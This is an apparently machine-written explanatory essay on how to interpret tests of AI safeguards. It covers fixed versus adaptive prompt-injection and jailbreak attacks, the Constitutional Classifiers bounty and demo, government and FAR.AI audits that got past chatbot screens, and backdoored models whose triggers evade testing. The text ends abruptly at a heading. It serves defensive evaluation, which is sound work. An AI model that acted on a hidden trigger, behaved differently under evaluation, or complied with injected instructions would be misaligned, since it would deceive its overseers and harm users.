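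In *On Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame*, Mikko Hypponen (2012) called missing Flame a failure for F-Secure and the whole industry, since other vendors had also received samples without noticing. Stuxnet, which attacked computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, and Duqu, a related program, had also gone undetected for more than a year. Hypponen thought a Western intelligence agency had most likely developed all three, and wrote that "as far as we can tell" the attackers had tested them against all the relevant antivirus products before release.

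The phrase matters because Hypponen inferred the tests from the outcome. F-Secure had no customer records or messages like those in the Scan4You trial. The inference is natural, since an agency that spends years on a secret operation would be careless not to run a few scans first. But malware that nobody has seen before can also pass scans without having been tested. Hypponen's account is more reliable about F-Secure's failure than about the attackers' methods. A vendor has no motive to invent a failure, but after missing malware for two years it may well prefer to believe that its opponents were exceptionally good.

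The security writer Bruce Schneier raised a similar objection in *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware* (2012). He replied that criminals test against commercial products too, so testing could not explain why vendors missed these programs for so long. The Scan4You trial later supported his point about criminals by showing that the developer of Citadel, a banking malware program, was testing against antivirus products. Hypponen regarded banking malware as something that antivirus could handle.

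Schneier suspected the difference was that the programs spread slowly and quietly, so vendors never treated the samples as a priority. This explanation fits Flame better than Stuxnet, which Hypponen says infected more than 100,000 computers around the world. Hypponen also attributes the neglect of Flame to its code, which looked more like a business database system than malware.

Kurt Wismer, a reader of Schneier's post, wrote that malware authors can easily get past the scanner a vendor distributes but find it hard to get past the vendor itself, so ordinary malware escapes detection only for a short time. Flame and Stuxnet were unusual because they also escaped the automated systems that vendors use to pick out probable malware from the many files they receive.

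Pre-testing can explain why a scanner passes a file on the day the file is released, but not why it still passes the file two years later, when the vendor has had a copy all along. Attackers can buy the scanner and test files against it, but they usually can't test them against the vendor's internal systems or analysts. Criminals paid Scan4You to keep their files from being shared with vendors, but the Flame samples show that sharing gives no protection if nobody examines the files.

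## Experiments on jailbreak screens with fixed and adaptive tests

Police records show that criminals pre-test malware, but not how often pre-testing works. Researchers can measure this directly for AI screens by playing the attacker. In a fixed test, they choose a set of attacks in advance, without adjusting them to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker, usually a program, sees how the defence responds and revises the attack, much as Scan4You's customers revised their malware. Running both tests on the same defence shows how much of a good fixed-test score it keeps when the attacker can adapt.

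Many of these experiments concern prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads. The AI assistants in these tests are agents, models that act through tools such as email and payment software. If the accountant asks an agent to sort the day's email, one message may contain text meant to make the agent send files to a stranger. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim and still wants the email sorted, so a defence that refuses everything is no help.

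The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. It differs from a screen's miss rate because an attack that the screen misses may still fail against the model.

### The gap between the two tests

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven earlier defences on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Some of the defences screen incoming text, and others change the model's instructions or its training. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack. With a small Qwen model, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With a small Llama model, it was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks, at about 24% compared with 12%.

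The table gives the Qwen results for four of the seven, for the model with no defence, and for RETA, the researchers' own defence.

| Defence | Worst fixed attack | Worst adaptive attack | Average of fixed attacks | Average of adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
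| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had the best fixed scores of the seven earlier defences, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded 50%, 30% and 25% of the time, respectively. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, scored much worse than PIGuard on the fixed test, but its score hardly changed on the adaptive one. A buyer relying on the fixed scores would have chosen PIGuard, which was probably the wrong choice against an adaptive attacker.

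The fixed tests used 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, chosen because the undefended model had already proved vulnerable on them. The worst-case attack success rate rose by 11 points even with no defence in place, so some of the 20-point average rise did not come from adapting to a defence. The averages over all attacks are a fairer comparison, because attacks on the undefended model succeeded about a third of the time in both tests. On that measure, PIGuard blocked nearly everything in the fixed tests but gave no protection in the adaptive ones.

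RETA trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, using a wide variety of machine-generated attacks. On average, 2.9% of attacks succeeded against it in both the fixed and the adaptive tests. The researchers were testing their own defence, and 40 cases are too few to distinguish a success rate of 3% from one of 8%. Still, the result is evidence that an attack success rate that is low in a fixed test can stay low in an adaptive one.

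In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

Some developers now limit their claims accordingly. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) introduces a detector for unsafe inputs and reports an adaptive test of it. On one model, the adaptive attacks succeeded for 98% of 50 harmful behaviours, and the detector flagged none of them. Its developers claim only that it detects attacks that nobody has adapted to it. Two other evaluations, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) and *PIDS-Bench* (2026), use only fixed attacks and explicitly exclude adaptive attackers from their scope. A reader who sees only the detection rates could miss this restriction.

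### Clean results from weak attacks

A defence can also score well on a fixed test because the attacks would have failed without it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that generates new attacks for each combination of model and defence. The attacking program is given only the success rate of each attempt and has six rounds to revise its attacks. The researchers compared these attacks with a standard fixed attack on ten defences and five models.

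On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases, or one in 389. Even a defence that did nothing would have shown an attack success rate near zero on this test. Installing PIGuard reduced the rate to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 70.2% to 47.4%. A company that looked only at the attack success rate would have credited PIGuard with the model's own resistance and missed the large drop in completed tasks.

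The fixed attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, an older model. PIGuard reduced that rate to 0.0% of 389 cases, which by the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.8%. That limit is valid only for more attacks of the same kind. When Ma and colleagues then ran the adaptive attack, it succeeded 28.0% of the time.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how much of a system's safety comes from its screen by counting the screen's blocks separately from the refusals of the model behind it. In three settings that a results table would describe identically, the same screen produced 0%, 41–45% and 99% of the refusals credited to it. In another comparison, two defended systems refused 100 and 91 out of 100 harmful requests, but the screen produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second. The second system may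 still be safe, but its operator would be wrong to expect a similar result from the same screen on a weaker model.

### Adaptive attacks that did worse

Adaptive attacks are sometimes weaker than fixed ones. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time, against 50.4% for the fixed attack. They also did worse on two other undefended models and against several weak defences. Ma and colleagues explain that AutoDojo has to produce new text rather than reuse the attacks it started from, and that its subtler attacks are less effective where a blunt one already works. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the risk.

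More information didn't always help the attacker. When the researchers gave the attack program the reasons its attempts against PIGuard had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to the attacks getting better at passing the filter but worse at influencing the agent. Cohen had suggested a similar tradeoff for viruses that stay under a detector's threshold.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a comparable effect for a jailbreak screen with several components. Rewording attacks to avoid one component got more of them past it, but the screen's overall detection rate, already high, improved. The developers suggest that the rewording may also have weakened patterns that another component relies on, but that would normally make attacks harder to catch, so it doesn't explain the improvement. The result still favours combining different kinds of check, though the rewording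 targeted only one of them, and an attacker could try to get past all of them at once.

An adaptive test can also be too weak. In *SecOPD* (2026), fixed attacks on an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, succeeded 28.9% of the time, simple adaptive attacks 5.5% and a stronger adaptive attack 94.0%. A tester who relied on the simple adaptive attacks would have thought the defence safer than one who relied on the fixed attacks. The strongest attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against the new defence that the paper proposes.

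He and colleagues had used the same attack program against a version of Meta-SecAlign, and it succeeded in only 12.5% of cases. The tasks differed, and the models and the amount of searching may have too. A report that a defense survived an adaptive test therefore means little unless it describes the attacker.

*RAISED* (2026) describes another defence against prompt injection. An adaptive attack program found no successful attacks in most of its set-ups, but the paper does not report this as robustness, on the grounds that a failed search is not evidence of it. That is slightly too strict. A failed search is some evidence of robustness if the same program usually succeeds against comparable defences, and almost none if it usually fails. Without that comparison, the paper was right not to report the result as robustness.

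### An output filter that leaked nothing

The best result for a screen under adaptive testing comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, into a chatbot's standing instructions and had an adaptive program try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. It is ordinary software that compares each reply with the standing instructions and blocks matching text. The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the 15,000 may refer to each of the two set-ups that included the filter. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

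The program based each round of attacks on the results of earlier ones, so the 15,000 attacks were not independent, and the chance of success could change during a run. The other defences show that a defence can fail after many rounds with little leakage. None of them leaked everything in the first 25 rounds, and one had only minor leaks until round 277, when it suddenly disclosed nearly everything. Treating the attacks as independent would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02%. If each run counts as a single trial instead, six runs without a leak leave an upper limit of about 39% on the chance that a run succeeds.

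In half of the runs, the filter also had few attacks left to stop because it was combined with all the other defences. When Deep and colleagues removed the filter from that combination, only 23 of 5,000 attacks caused any leaks, all of them minor.

A better reason to trust the filter is that the operator knows in advance exactly which secrets it must protect. Software that compares text will block an exact copy however the attacker persuaded the model to produce it, so for exact copies, thousands of attempts mainly confirm that the software works. However, the researchers scored leaks by the same kind of matching. They acknowledge that a leak in altered form would have passed the filter and then been counted as clean. They also tested the filter only on attacks, so they didn't measure how often it would block a harmless reply that happened to share a phrase with the instructions.

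### Exact targets and judged harm

A screen for chemical weapons advice has a harder task, because no operator can list every harmful reply in advance. The screen has to classify replies by their meaning, and so does whoever scores the test. Prompt injection falls in between, because the screen has to classify text as hostile or not, but the tester can usually use a program to check whether an attack worked, for example whether the agent sent money.

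Jailbreak judges disagree about the same replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. On a set of 400 replies, their F1 scores ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. F1 combines the share of successful jailbreaks that a judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. On a second set, which contained no outright refusals, about a third of one judge's positive verdicts were wrong. The human labels are also imperfect. Three people labelled each reply in the first set, and their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect.

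These errors matter most when the success rate is low. The best judge in Mu's comparison wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in the first set as successes, and 3.9% in the second. With similar replies, a system that nobody had jailbroken could appear to have a success rate of 4% to 6%. A judge that is too strict would miss successful jailbreaks and make a vulnerable system look safe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) adds that studies differ in how they define harm, choose attacks and score replies, which makes their success rates hard to compare. A 0% success rate in a test that counts only exact copies of three secrets therefore means something very different from a 0% rate in a test for harmful advice.

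### Failures against attacks already in circulation

A fixed test is more useful for rejecting a screen than for approving one, since a screen that fails against known attacks needs no adaptive test. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six published defences that work on incoming messages. They tested 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models and did not adapt the prompts to any defence.

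With no defence, the prompts succeeded 13.33% of the time on average. With the five defences that examine single messages, the average ranged from 10.66% to 16.00%. The choice of model mattered far more. Without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while the other two complied with 24 and 56. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the success rate was higher than with no defence. Many of those increases were small enough to be due to chance, but one defence raised the rate on a vulnerable model from 24% to 38%.

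One filter flagged none of 3,000 records. The records came from running the same 100 prompts on six models at five settings, so the filter had far fewer than 3,000 separate chances to catch something. Its designers had also warned that it wasn't suited to prompts written by people. It had learned to recognise one family of machine-generated attacks, much as some malware detectors had learned to recognise packers.

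The sixth defence monitors whole conversations, and its developers had reported a success rate of 93% on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues ran it on 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. It flagged 306 of those (12.11%) and 523 of the other 3,474 (about 15%). Successful jailbreaks made up 42.1% of all the conversations and 42.9% of those the monitor passed, so a clean result was no evidence that a conversation was free of them.

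The audit did not repeat the original test exactly. The published description left out the rule for when to stop a conversation, so the auditors supplied their own, and half of their runs scored messages by keywords. A better implementation might have caught more. But an operator installing the monitor from the published description would have had to make the same choices, with only the 93% figure as a guide.

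## Contests, paid red teams and covert audits of deployed AI systems

Most of the experiments so far set a program against a defence in simulated tasks. Companies and governments also have people attack deployed AI systems, or close versions of them. Some pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, some hold public contests, and some send investigators posing as ordinary customers. Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the screens that guard Claude, are a useful case because the company published the results of a search that found nothing and then continued testing.

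### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

In the first trial, Anthropic invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype of the screen, which guarded the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. No one succeeded, although Anthropic estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months.

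The 3/n rule works for hours as well as for samples. With no success in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work. Twenty-five people working full time work 1,000 hours in a week, so even at this limit a team that size could find about one a week. Counting people instead of hours, the upper limit is about 1.6% of similar participants succeeding with the same effort, which averaged 16 hours each.

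The rule assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, which is unlikely. Jailbreakers learn from failed attempts, so a person's hundredth hour is probably more likely to succeed than someone else's first. Anthropic also counted people as active if they had made at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, which a beginner could do in an evening. The limit of one success per 1,000 hours applies only to that mix of people attacking that version of the screen.

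Anthropic didn't consider the prototype practical to deploy because it used a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless questions. Some of its strength probably came from this excessive strictness. The company then built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude, and with them 4.4% did, or about 440. These successes are compatible with the result of the first trial, since getting one forbidden answer is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on ten questions. But the 183 participants had attacked only the prototype, so their failure was weaker evidence about the improved version.

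### The public demo

Anthropic opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants again attacked a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time over eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, counting a team of two as one participant. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak, that another participant's jailbreak was borderline, and that the other two participants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

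If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported a second search without a universal jailbreak. If participants spread their effort evenly over the week, the first five days would have given an upper limit of about 1.1 complete passes per 1,000 hours, but the last two days produced about 3.8. If each pass had been equally likely to come on any of the seven days, the chance that all four came in the last two would have been about 1 in 150. Participants may have improved with practice, or stronger ones may have joined after Anthropic announced cash prizes on 5 February. Either would make a limit calculated early in the week misleading by the end of it.

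The demo does not contradict the first trial, however. By Anthropic's estimate, the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and they found one universal jailbreak. That rate is well within the earlier limit of one per 1,000 hours. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the demo, testers would still have had about a 44% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours. The four complete passes come to about 1.1 per 1,000 hours, slightly above the limit, but at least two of them would not have counted as universal jailbreaks.

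The two trials are hard to compare more closely because the demo had fewer questions, covered only chemical weapons and may have used a different version of the guarded system. Anthropic also selected the participants differently. The 339 had passed at least one level, whereas the 183 had made a certain number of attempts. Including everyone who tried the demo raises the total to 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours, and lowers the rate to about one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours. The rate for the 339 is the better guide to attackers with some skill, and the rate for all users is the better guide to the general public.

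The demo also gave attackers unusually good feedback. An automated grader, a prompted version of Claude, compared each reply with one from an unguarded model and checked whether it contained enough of the same detail, so participants learned at once whether they had passed. A criminal can see immediately whether the scanner blocked a request, but would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right, which is slower and more dangerous. Customers of Scan4You could also see immediately whether they had been caught, but they didn't have this second problem, because their malware still did what its author had written it to do.

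Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo. In normal use, it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and update the classifiers when someone found a weakness, because the screen runs on its own servers. It deliberately gave up this advantage for the demo, so attackers would probably succeed less often against a company that was watching them than they did in the demo.

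The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a corrected run. It regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, since a grading error could have hidden another complete pass. Most people whose submission the grader refused simply ran it again, so the errors probably made little difference. But even a small grading error rate is worth checking in a trial where one success changes the conclusion.

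### The newer version

After the demo, Anthropic found in further tests that its first-generation classifiers were still vulnerable to two broad kinds of attack. It then developed the two-stage system described earlier. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on that system without finding a universal jailbreak. For each trial, the table gives the 95% upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks, treating hours as independent.

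| Trial | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Upper limit per 1,000 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Public demo | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Newer system | 1,700 | 0 | 1.8 |

The newer system has the highest limit only because people spent the least time attacking it. If it were only as hard to break as the demo system, 1,700 hours of attacks would still have about a 63% chance of producing no universal jailbreak. Showing with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than once per 3,700 hours would take about 11,000 hours without a success.

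One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate for any technique Anthropic has tested. That rate probably makes the result look stronger than it is. The attempts were made over 1,700 hours, at nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on one another rather than independent trials.

A comparison of two designs is better evidence of progress than the absence of a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic replaced its separate classifiers for messages and replies with one that reads both together, the number of successful jailbreaks in human red-teaming fell by more than half. That change alone increased computation by 50%, but a two-stage design reduced the extra computation to about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The new system also refuses far fewer harmless questions, so the improvement didn't come from lowering the threshold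 for refusal.

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they lowered its score from 74% to as low as 32%. A person who gets past the screen may therefore receive bad advice. But the loss varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic takes this as a warning that attackers could find ones that weaken the model less.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

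### What experts can do in seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's specialists have a much higher success rate than the participants in Anthropic's trials. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. Companies cooperated with these tests so that they could fix the weaknesses. The Institute counted a jailbreak as successful only if it reliably got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

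The Institute also timed expert attacks on two systems' safeguards against biological misuse. For the first system, the expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For the second, released six months later, the attack required a new universal jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

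At the rate in Anthropic's demo, one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, experts would have about a 1 in 530 chance of finding one in seven hours. The Institute does not name the system, so it may have been easier to break than Anthropic's. But the attackers' skill probably matters a great deal too, and a per-hour limit based on volunteers should not be applied to specialists. The 40-fold figure rests on one result for each of two systems, so it is better evidence of a large improvement than of its exact size.

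Progress has been uneven. Some recent systems still fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks. The Institute found it much easier to break safeguards outside biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were particularly hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The Institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A buyer therefore can't infer from a strong result on biology that the same chatbot has good safeguards against fraud, or that the company's next model will have them.

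Government testers in the United States have also found weaknesses in leading systems. According to teiss, Anthropic gave the testers access to public and unreleased models, along with documents about known vulnerabilities. The testers found ways around its safeguards, and the company says it has patched these weaknesses. Such access makes a search more thorough than a public contest. But the findings may not apply to later versions, because a patch may remove a known weakness and a change to the system can introduce a new one.

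### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Tests by different organisations are hard to compare because they use different attackers and definitions. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to solve this by attacking four leading models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its announcement of 29 July, ranks the models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The tools combined known techniques automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts.

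| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain FAR.AI tested, and an attack limited to cyber misuse cost $24. For the two weaker models, the testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks, some built from techniques anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. An operator choosing between these models would learn a lot from these results, because the differences are far too large to be due to chance or small variations in the test.

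The $14,000 figure needs more care because it comes from a search that found nothing. By the 3/n rule, an attacker would have to spend about $42,000 without success to show with 95% confidence that the average cost of a universal jailbreak is above $14,000. FAR.AI estimates the figure in its own way, but under any method it is the cost of searching with these tools, not what a specialist would charge or what someone with a better idea would spend.

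FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It says it held back some attacks and that its headline costs assume a low-effort attacker. With expert attackers, the number of universal jailbreaks rose about tenfold for some models. This probably explains why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in two systems, while the UK Institute had found them in every system it tested, though the Institute's published results cover older models.

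A low cost of breaking one model also matters to people who never use it. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try another model, so safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. A strong screen may then protect one company's reputation better than it protects the public. FAR.AI also mentions that trying several models may take time and expose the attacker to detection at each company, which would weaken the argument. It would be weaker still if every company adopted the defences its rivals already use. FAR.AI's accompanying standard requires only this, and it treats failing the standard as more informative than meeting it.

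### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, undercover testers from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get help planning attacks from the four most widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the trials described so far, the companies had invited the attackers, or the attackers relied on automated tools. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), made public on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots gave information a malicious person could use.

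GAO consulted experts to choose two scenarios, one intended to cause mass casualties and the other economic harm, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. The testers triggered every chatbot's safeguards, which refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. They then got past them with common techniques, and each test took less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

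*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the order of events in more detail. The testers posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, and these failed on all four chatbots. The testers then improvised, basing each new message on the last reply, and succeeded on all four. They had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours, and used less than half of that. If GAO had stopped after the prepared prompts, it would have reported four clean results. Researchers found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests in the laboratory, but here it appeared in commercial products.

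The safeguards also acted too late to keep the information from the tester. One company suspended the undercover account only after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. An operator who counted refusals, deletions and suspensions would have found plenty of evidence that the screens were working. A late suspension can't take back the information, but it may still stop a person from refining a plan or lead to a police report.

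GAO ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often. Even if the testers had only a 50% chance of success in each test, they would succeed in all four about one time in 16. GAO also withheld which chatbot produced each result, so readers can't use the tests to rank them.

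How much harm the information could do is also uncertain. GAO counted a plan as viable if a person could probably carry it out, which does not mean it expected the attack to succeed. The investigators could not safely check every step, and they found errors in the plans. None of the information was new, but GAO concluded that the chatbots made it faster to assemble, taking hours when a person might have needed weeks or months. That speed could matter most to someone with little knowledge or patience.

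The companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The tests therefore describe products that had already changed by the time the public read the results. The same limit applies to any good results the companies published before the changes. GAO had already concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, and it would take a new test to know whether the improvements have changed that.

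OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. The figure isn't a miss rate, because OpenAI graded its own product and many of the responses were probably harmless or refusals. It could still be correct without contradicting GAO, because OpenAI judged the replies while GAO judged the finished plan, and several permissible replies can add up to an impermissible one, as Glukhov and colleagues argued.

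According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined tester can sometimes obtain harmful content, and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that the tested accounts were under a separate moderation policy. If so, the result for Grok may not apply to its other users, but real customers were still using the product that was tested.

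GAO's results for ChatGPT and Claude are also compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak in models from the same two companies, because the tests measured different things. FAR.AI looked for a reusable jailbreak that worked on most requests in a domain, while GAO's testers needed only one usable plan and could spend hours trying to get it from a single chatbot. GAO also tested in the spring, while FAR.AI tested models available in July. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it thinks they pose the greatest risk of real harm. That makes sense for a weapon that requires expert help at many stages, but one successful conversation may be enough for a simpler attack, in which case a low rate of universal jailbreaks offers little reassurance.

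### What companies learn from real misuse

Contests and audits use people who pretend to be attackers. Companies can also study real attackers, as Anthropic does in periodic reports on misuse of its models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and research on dangerous viruses.

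Anthropic observed a group using Claude to test its malware against antivirus products. AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and, if they did, rebuilt it and checked again. Once nothing detected it, the group prepared it for live operations. The group's activity matched public reports about the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, though the attribution to Russia is Anthropic's own assessment. This is unusually direct evidence of such testing, which Hypponen could only infer in the cases of Stuxnet and Flame.

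In another case, an unauthorised AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for getting it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which the laboratory could use to train its own model. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. The low miss rate in these trials would have been a poor guide to that campaign, because the laboratory had already discarded the techniques that failed.

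The report also suggests that screens change what attackers do. A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on a dangerous influenza virus. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block work of this kind, so the researcher did all of it on the weakest models. Anthropic judged that they gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design, and does not claim that the researcher intended harm. In a second case, the developer of a platform for biologists set it up to send a competitor's model any questions that Claude would refuse. The screen stopped Claude from answering them, but the competitor's model may have answered them. This is the displacement that FAR.AI warned about, and Anthropic can't tell from its own records how often it happens.

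Anthropic found some of these operations because of its classifiers. The investigation of the biologists' platform began with a request that a classifier had blocked. But the investigators could see only part of the activity, because much of it came through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep customers' messages. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

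In two other biological cases, involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through, which Anthropic says was by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas this work concerned new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Whether this counts as a miss depends on the definition of harm, and an outsider worried about toxins might say that it does. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such cases, and that providers will need to verify who their users are and keep some records.

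### Misuse that nobody detects

Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic also studied attackers' methods in a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample includes only people whom automated safeguards or human investigators had caught, so readers cannot tell from it whether those accounts were nearly all the cyber misuse on the platform or a tenth of it.

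A change in the number would also be hard to interpret. If Anthropic banned twice as many accounts next year, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have become better at finding it. A fall could mean that attackers had given up or that they had moved out of sight. Trend Micro faced the same ambiguity after Scan4You closed.

A company could roughly estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose that automated filters flag 500 accounts, and that investigators working separately find 100, of which the filters had flagged 50. The filters would then seem to catch about half of all misuse, which suggests a total of about 1,000 accounts. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

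The estimate works only if the two methods are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Investigators follow up what the filters flag, as they did with the biologists' platform, so they tend to find accounts the filters have already caught. The filters would then appear to miss less than they do. A careful attacker whose messages look ordinary may escape both methods. The calculation also leaves out any messages the company doesn't keep.

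The September report also contains a clean result. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and points out that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may well explain this result, since attackers who can't get help from a stronger model have a reason to use a weaker one. But the general public could not use Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a recent model, so attackers had less opportunity to misuse these models than the older ones in the report. Some attackers may also have used them without Anthropic noticing.

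## Scans for backdoors in AI models

When a scanner misses a backdoor, only the attacker knows, whereas people who get past a jailbreak screen can usually tell from the reply. Suppose an accountant downloads an open-weight model to check invoices, and somebody has trained it to approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. The model works as well as one without the backdoor until an invoice contains that phrase, and the wrong approval then looks like an ordinary mistake.

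Finding the trigger phrase by trial and error is impractical. Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, reads text in pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, which allows about 33 trillion sequences of three pieces. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about a thousand years. The trigger also may not be a phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which models behaved helpfully during evaluation but switched to harmful behaviour depending on circumstances such as the current year. Testing can miss such a trigger entirely, even if it is later present in every conversation.

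Antivirus vendors often learn later that they missed a piece of malware, when a customer reports damage or another vendor adds a signature for it. Makers of backdoor scanners get very few such corrections. Most of what they know about their miss rates comes from tests on models in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves and so know the trigger.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

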